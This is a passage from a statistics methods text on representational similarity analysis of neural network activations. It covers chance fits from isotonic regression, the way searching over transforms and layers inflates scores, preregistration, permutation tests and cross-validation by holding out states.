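Soloff, Guntuboyina and Pitman (2018), in *Distribution-free properties of isotonic regression*, show where the harmonic number comes from. The running averages of the noise are the average of the first value, of the first two, of the first three and so on. When these averages are sorted, each fitted value has the same distribution as the running average in the same position. An average of k independent values with variance 1 has variance 1/k, so the expected sum of squares of all the fitted values is Hₙ.

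The result does not require normal noise. Soloff and colleagues give a more general formula for values that all correlate equally with one another. Shuffling a fixed list produces such values, with a correlation of −1/(n − 1), and the formula again gives an expected R² of (Hₙ − 1)/(n − 1). The 7.7% therefore applies to any 45 distances that the researcher shuffles freely among the pairs.

The isotonic fit's R² of 7.7% corresponds to a correlation of 0.28. Comparing it with the straight line's expected 2.3% understates the difference, because half of that 2.3% comes from falling lines, which contradict the hypothesis. A line that can only rise explains 1.1% on average, about a seventh of the isotonic figure.

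Ties reduce the freedom that a fitted transform adds. *On the risk of convex-constrained least squares estimators under misspecification* (2017) shows that when the values fall into groups of equal size, the effective dimension depends on the number of groups, not the number of values.

| Fit to 45 noise values | Expected dimension, including the mean | Expected R² |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 2 | 2.3% |
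| Isotonic, two groups | 1.5 | 1.1% |
| Isotonic, nine groups of five | 2.83 | 4.2% |
| Isotonic, no ties | 4.39 | 7.7% |

If a hypothesis has only two distinct distances, isotonic regression fits no better than a straight line whose slope can't be negative. With more states, isotonic regression is expected to fit noise less closely. For 16 states, which form 120 pairs, it is expected to explain 3.7% of the variance in noise if no hypothesised distances are tied.

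The amount of freedom also depends on the activations. *An analysis of binary isotonic regression* (Rossellini, Barber and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier results on how the number of steps grows with n. The number grows like the logarithm of n when there is no signal, is at most of the order of the cube root of n when there is a rising trend with normally distributed noise, and equals n when every value is higher than the one before. A researcher therefore cannot state in advance how many parameters an isotonic fit will use, only that there will be no more than the number of different hypothesised distances.

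### Why shared states make chance fits more common

Real distances are not independent, because each state belongs to many pairs. Suppose a network places nine of ten states at equal distances apart and the tenth further away from all of them. If the outlying state is at one end of a hypothesised ten-state chain, it belongs to one of the nine neighbouring pairs, one of the eight two-step pairs, and so on up to the only nine-step pair. The average activation distance then rises with every additional step, and isotonic regression explains 14% of the variance even though the layout does not resemble a chain.

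Two of the ten states are at an end, so a random assignment of labels produces this fit 20% of the time. With independent noise and nine equal groups, a fit of 14% or more would occur only about 5% of the time. The straight line also explains more variance by chance in this network, averaging 3.3% over all assignments of labels, compared with 2.3% for independent values.

The researcher effectively has ten observations, not 45. A significance test that treats the 45 distances as independent will too often give a significant result for the whole structure when only one state is unusual.

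### Why Spearman's rho does not have this problem

Isotonic regression and Spearman's rho both use only the order of the hypothesised distances, but Spearman's rho replaces both lists with ranks by a fixed rule, so the activations cannot influence how the hypothesised distances are transformed. When the lists are unrelated, Spearman's rho averages zero because positive and negative values cancel, while isotonic R² averages above zero because it cannot be negative.

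Spearman's rho and isotonic regression also differ in how much a failed prediction affects them. In the noisy chain example, the three-step pair's activation distance of 1.75 falls between the 1.70 and 1.80 of the two-step pairs, which lowers Spearman's rho to 0.833. Isotonic regression fits 1.75 to all three pairs and still reaches an R² of 0.992, because its curve can be flat between two and three steps.

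Isotonic R² still depends on the scale of the activation distances. Squaring them changes which errors are large, and so changes R², but leaves Spearman's rho the same. Researchers who want to test only order therefore have little reason to use isotonic R².

### What a free transform does to comparisons

In the same noisy example, isotonic regression raises the Pearson correlation of the number of steps from 0.891 to 0.996. This equals the score of the rival hypothesis, "neighbours or not", because the fitted curve has turned the graded hypothesis into the same binary distinction.

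A flat stretch in an isotonic transform merges adjacent distance levels, so the graded hypothesis with such a transform can reproduce the fit of any coarser version of itself, including "neighbours or not", and can never fit worse. Even if the network distinguishes only neighbours from non-neighbours, noise among the longer distances will usually give the graded hypothesis a slightly higher score. A researcher who picks the better fit would then usually choose the wrong hypothesis.

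A free transform also removes the difference between d and d². Distances are never negative, so the non-decreasing functions of d² are the same as those of d, and the two hypotheses have the same best fit and the same R². The score therefore cannot show whether the steps of a chain point in one direction or in perpendicular directions. The same happens within the family dᵖ, where starting from d² only halves the fitted exponent. That exponent can still be informative if the researcher reports it with its uncertainty, and not just the correlation it produced.

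### How the choices multiply

The transform is seldom the only thing a researcher can choose. Four transforms, two correlation coefficients, three distance measures and 32 layers make 768 combinations. Some of these give the same score, because Spearman's rho is the same for all four transforms, and the same for Euclidean and squared Euclidean distance. That leaves 12 distinct Pearson scores and two Spearman scores per layer, or 448 in total. A researcher who commits to Spearman's rho has only 64 scores to choose from.

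Searching over layers can easily inflate a chance correlation more than searching over transforms. A ten-state chain has 45 pairwise distances. If the measured distances are independent noise, their Pearson correlation with the hypothesised ones has a standard deviation of 0.15 around zero. On this chain, d² and the reversed exponential, 1 − exp(−d), correlate at 0.62, so reporting the better of the two raises the average chance correlation from 0 to about 0.05. Reporting the best of 32 layers would raise it to about 0.3 if the layers were independent. The real increase is smaller because neighbouring layers usually resemble each other.

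*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* derives a general limit. For M comparisons, the expected best score exceeds the average chance score by at most a constant times √log M. This limit grows slowly but indefinitely, and trying more layers, transforms and distance measures always creates more opportunities for a high score by chance.

### Fixing the transform in advance

The simplest remedy is to choose the transform before looking at the activations, and to deposit the plan publicly so that readers can check it. Cacioli did this in the Weber's-law study. The registered plan named three candidates for two numbers x and y:

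- the plain difference, |x − y|
- the difference of the logs, |log x − log y|
- a power function, |x^β − y^β|, with β fitted to the activation distances.

The power function contains the plain difference at β = 1 and approaches the difference of the logs, apart from scale, as β approaches 0. Its best R² can therefore never be lower than that of the other two. To make the comparison fairer, Cacioli used the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which adds a penalty for each fitted parameter. For a regression with m observations and k parameters, up to a constant,

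AIC = m × log(sum of squared errors / m) + 2k

A lower AIC is better. With Cacioli's 325 distances, the extra parameter has to reduce the squared error by more than 0.6% to lower the AIC. For durations in Llama, the power function had the lowest AIC in nine of 16 layers, and the difference of the logs had the lowest in the other seven. For numbers, the fitted β was about 0.01, so the power function was almost the same as the logarithm.

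The penalty is probably too small here, because the formula treats the 325 distances as independent although they come from only 26 numbers. With 26 independent observations, the same parameter would have to reduce the error by 7.4%. This affects the choice between the power function and the logarithm, but not between the logarithm and the plain difference, which have the same number of parameters.

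Because β transforms the numbers and not the finished distances, fitting it can raise a rank correlation too.

Cacioli's plan also limited other choices. The difference of the logs had to beat the plain difference on both Spearman's rho and AIC, in at least nine layers, and in at least two of the three domains (numbers, durations and lengths). The plan treated cosine and Euclidean distance as equally important. A result from one favourable layer or distance measure could not have met these conditions.

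In Cacioli's study of digit boundaries, the plan fixed the extra distance at 1.0 instead of fitting it, so the improvement in fit could not come from a parameter adjusted to the activations. The plan also specified the control positions, 15 and 150, in advance.

However, a plan can commit the researcher to a bad value, and the extra distance of 1.0 may have been too large. If a registered transform fails, the researcher does not know whether the formal model is wrong or only the transform. The plan can also list too few candidates. Cacioli left out monotone splines because the theory behind the study gave no reason to include them, so a curve outside the three families could still fit better.

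Registration makes departures from the plan visible, but it doesn't guarantee that the researcher follows the plan. Cacioli lists several departures, including not running a version of the duration and length tests with a single unit of measurement, which the plan required after a failed check. Cacioli also added the Qwen model after registration and labels those results exploratory.

### Shuffling the labels and repeating the search

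A researcher who has already searched can still measure how well the same search does by chance. To do this, the researcher extends the Mantel test by repeating the whole search after each shuffle of the state labels:

1. Compute the score for every transform, distance measure and layer in the search, fitting any length scale or exponent, and keep the highest.
2. Shuffle the states of the hypothesised matrix, moving each state's row and column together.
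3. Repeat the whole search, including the fitting, and record the new highest score.
4. Do this K times and count how many of the recorded scores are at least as high as the original one.

The p-value is (1 + that count)/(K + 1). It accounts for distances that share a state, because shuffling moves all of a state's distances together, and for the search, because the same search is run on every shuffled data set.

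Each shuffle has to be the same for all layers. Separate shuffles would make the layers independent, and the best of many independent scores is higher than the best of many similar ones, so the test would be too strict. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) compares vision and language models by applying one shuffle to every layer and searching all pairs of layers again each time.

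When a researcher reports the best of several scores, the correction has to apply to the maximum, because correcting each score separately beforehand is not enough. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* shows this with pairs of artificial networks whose layers contain only independent random numbers. As the number of layers rises from 2 to 128, the best raw CKA score increases. It also increases if the researcher calibrates each pair of layers before taking the maximum. Calibrating the maximum itself removes the increase.

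The same method works for a search over transforms. In *Adaptive Geo-Topological Independence Criterion*, Lin and Kriegeskorte (2018) use the same kind of transform as in their 2024 study and search for the lower and upper bounds that give the highest distance correlation. They compare this maximum with the maxima from shuffled data, which keeps the false positive rate at 5%. *Topological Representational Similarity Analysis in Brains and Beyond* (2024) uses the same kind of adaptive search and permutation test.

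Computing time can become a problem. Ten candidate thresholds give 45 pairs of bounds for one matrix, and 2,025 combinations if each of the two matrices has its own bounds. Testing all 2,025 on each of 1,000 shuffles means computing about two million scores for a single layer.

When a search mixes statistics, the scores must first be made comparable, because CKA's high baseline would usually give it the highest raw score. The researcher can convert each score into its own p-value, take the smallest, and compare it with the smallest p-values obtained from shuffled data. One of Lin and Kriegeskorte's variants handles the different baselines by dividing each score by its value on shuffled data before taking the maximum.

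Very small models cannot pass the test, however well they fit. Four states have 24 possible orders, but reversing an order leaves the distances along a chain unchanged, so only 12 arrangements differ. The smallest possible exact p-value is therefore 1/12, or 8.3%. With five states it is 1/60, or 1.7%.

Shuffling also assumes that the labels would be interchangeable if the hypothesis were false. Suppose five of the states are nouns and five are verbs, and the hypothesis places the nouns close together for reasons unrelated to word class. A network that separates nouns from verbs would pass the test, because almost every shuffle mixes the two classes. The researcher can prevent this by shuffling only within each class, but this leaves fewer possible arrangements.

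A significant result means that some relation exists between the hypothesis and the activations, but it does not support the particular transform that the search selected. It also covers only the choices that the researcher repeats in the test, so it does not account for any transform discarded after an informal look at the data.

### Holding out states

Cross-validation tests whether a fitted transform works on data not used to fit it. In RSA, the researcher has to hold out whole states rather than individual pairs, because pairs share states. With ten states, each state belongs to nine pairs, so if the researcher holds out a random fifth of the pairs, nearly every state in the test also appears in the pairs used for fitting.

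The network with one outlying state shows why this is a problem. If that state is at the end of the hypothesised chain, the pairs used for fitting produce a rising curve, which also fits the remaining pairs that include the state. If the researcher instead splits the states into two sets of five, only one set contains the outlying state. A curve fitted to that set rises, but the activation distances in the other set are all equal, so there is no variation for it to predict. A curve fitted to the other set is flat, so neither fit supports the chain.

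Schütt and colleagues built a two-factor version of this procedure for brain recordings. It fits the transform or other parameters on one group of subjects and stimuli, then tests the result on subjects and stimuli that are both new. In work on neural networks, training runs with different random starting points could replace subjects, so a curve that fits only one run would fail the test. The layer also has to be chosen using only the fitting data.

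Splitting the states into test sets discards much of the data, because the score never uses distances between states in different sets. With ten states in two sets of five, each set contains ten distances, so the test uses only 20 of the 45. Schütt and colleagues require at least six stimuli, which gives two test sets with three distances each. They recommend two sets for fewer than 12 stimuli, three from 12, four from 24 and five from 40, though they chose these limits informally. The result also depends on how the states are split, so the researcher should repeat the test with different random splits.

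Six states may still be too few to test a transform. If a test set contains three consecutive states of a chain, its distances are 1, 1 and 2, and with only two different values, every increasing transform gives the same Pearson correlation. An isotonic curve can also lack a fitted value for the longest distance. A ten-state chain has only one pair that is nine steps apart, and if that pair is in the test set, the researcher has to extend the curve by some rule. A transform with a fitted exponent or length scale gives a value at every distance, which is a practical reason to prefer it when there are few states.

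Cross-validation makes the comparison between graded and two-valued hypotheses fairer, because steps that isotonic regression fitted to noise will usually not improve predictions for new states. But it cannot distinguish d from d² under a free monotone transform, because both give the same fitted values and therefore the same predictions on the test data.

### Reporting every transform

A table of the scores for all the transforms takes almost no extra work and often shows whether the choice of transform matters. If a graded hypothesis beats its rivals with d², d, log d and exp(−d/l), readers don't have to worry about how the researcher chose among them. If it wins with only one, the conclusion depends on that transform. For a fitted constant, the equivalent is a curve that shows the score at every value of l or p, not just the best one.

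You and colleagues do something similar with a parameter τ that controls how exactly two networks must agree on a distance. After rescaling the distances in both networks, they give each pair that both networks treat as neighbours the weight

exp(−|log D₁ − log D₂| / τ)

where D₁ and D₂ are the two rescaled distances. If these differ by 10%, the weight is 0.91 at τ = 1 but less than 0.0001 at τ = 0.01. With a large τ, agreement between vision and language models increases with the models' capability. As τ shrinks, agreement falls and the trend flattens. A study that reported only one value could have found either strong convergence or almost none. You and colleagues also repeated the analysis with other ways of rescaling the distances, and the pattern held.

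Complete reporting does not correct the p-values, and readers cannot verify that a table is complete. Reporting works best alongside a registered list of transforms or a shuffling test that covers the same table.

### When the theory leaves the transform open

Someone could object that this treats legitimate uncertainty as a fault. A theory may predict that a network represents a graph without predicting how activation distance grows with the number of steps. Requiring the researcher to name a transform would then add an assumption that isn't part of the theory, and a poor choice could make a correct theory look wrong, as exp(−d) does for evenly spaced states on a line.

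Schütt and colleagues give evidence for this objection. In one version of their simulated brain recordings, each measurement averaged the activity of many nearby network units, but the analysis was not given the size of the area averaged. Some analyses that ignored this averaging systematically identified the wrong layer. Models fitted by selecting among several averaging areas, with cross-validation to account for the selection, still distinguished the layers well. A wrong fixed assumption can therefore cause larger errors than a fitted parameter whose fitting is accounted for.

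A theory can leave the transform open, but the test then has to match what the theory does predict. If it predicts only that more steps mean more distance, a rank correlation such as rho-a can test this without any fitting. If it predicts exponential decay at an unknown rate, the researcher can fit l on some states and test the prediction on others. Rival hypotheses should be tested the same way, with their own fitted constants where their theories leave something open. A rival with only two distance values has no spacing to adjust, so only scores on new states compare it fairly with a graded one.

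If a theory does not specify which transform to use, finding that one fits best is not evidence for the theory. If a researcher tries four transforms and the logarithm fits best, the result suggests logarithmic compression as a hypothesis to test on a new set of states or another network.

Isotonic regression gives the highest R² that any non-decreasing transform of d can reach on the data used for fitting. If a graph hypothesis has an isotonic R² of only 0.10, looking for a better transform is pointless, and the researcher should change the graph or the measure of activation distance. A high isotonic R² is harder to interpret, but a plot of the fitted steps shows whether the curve bends, levels off or jumps, and so which transform to test on new states.
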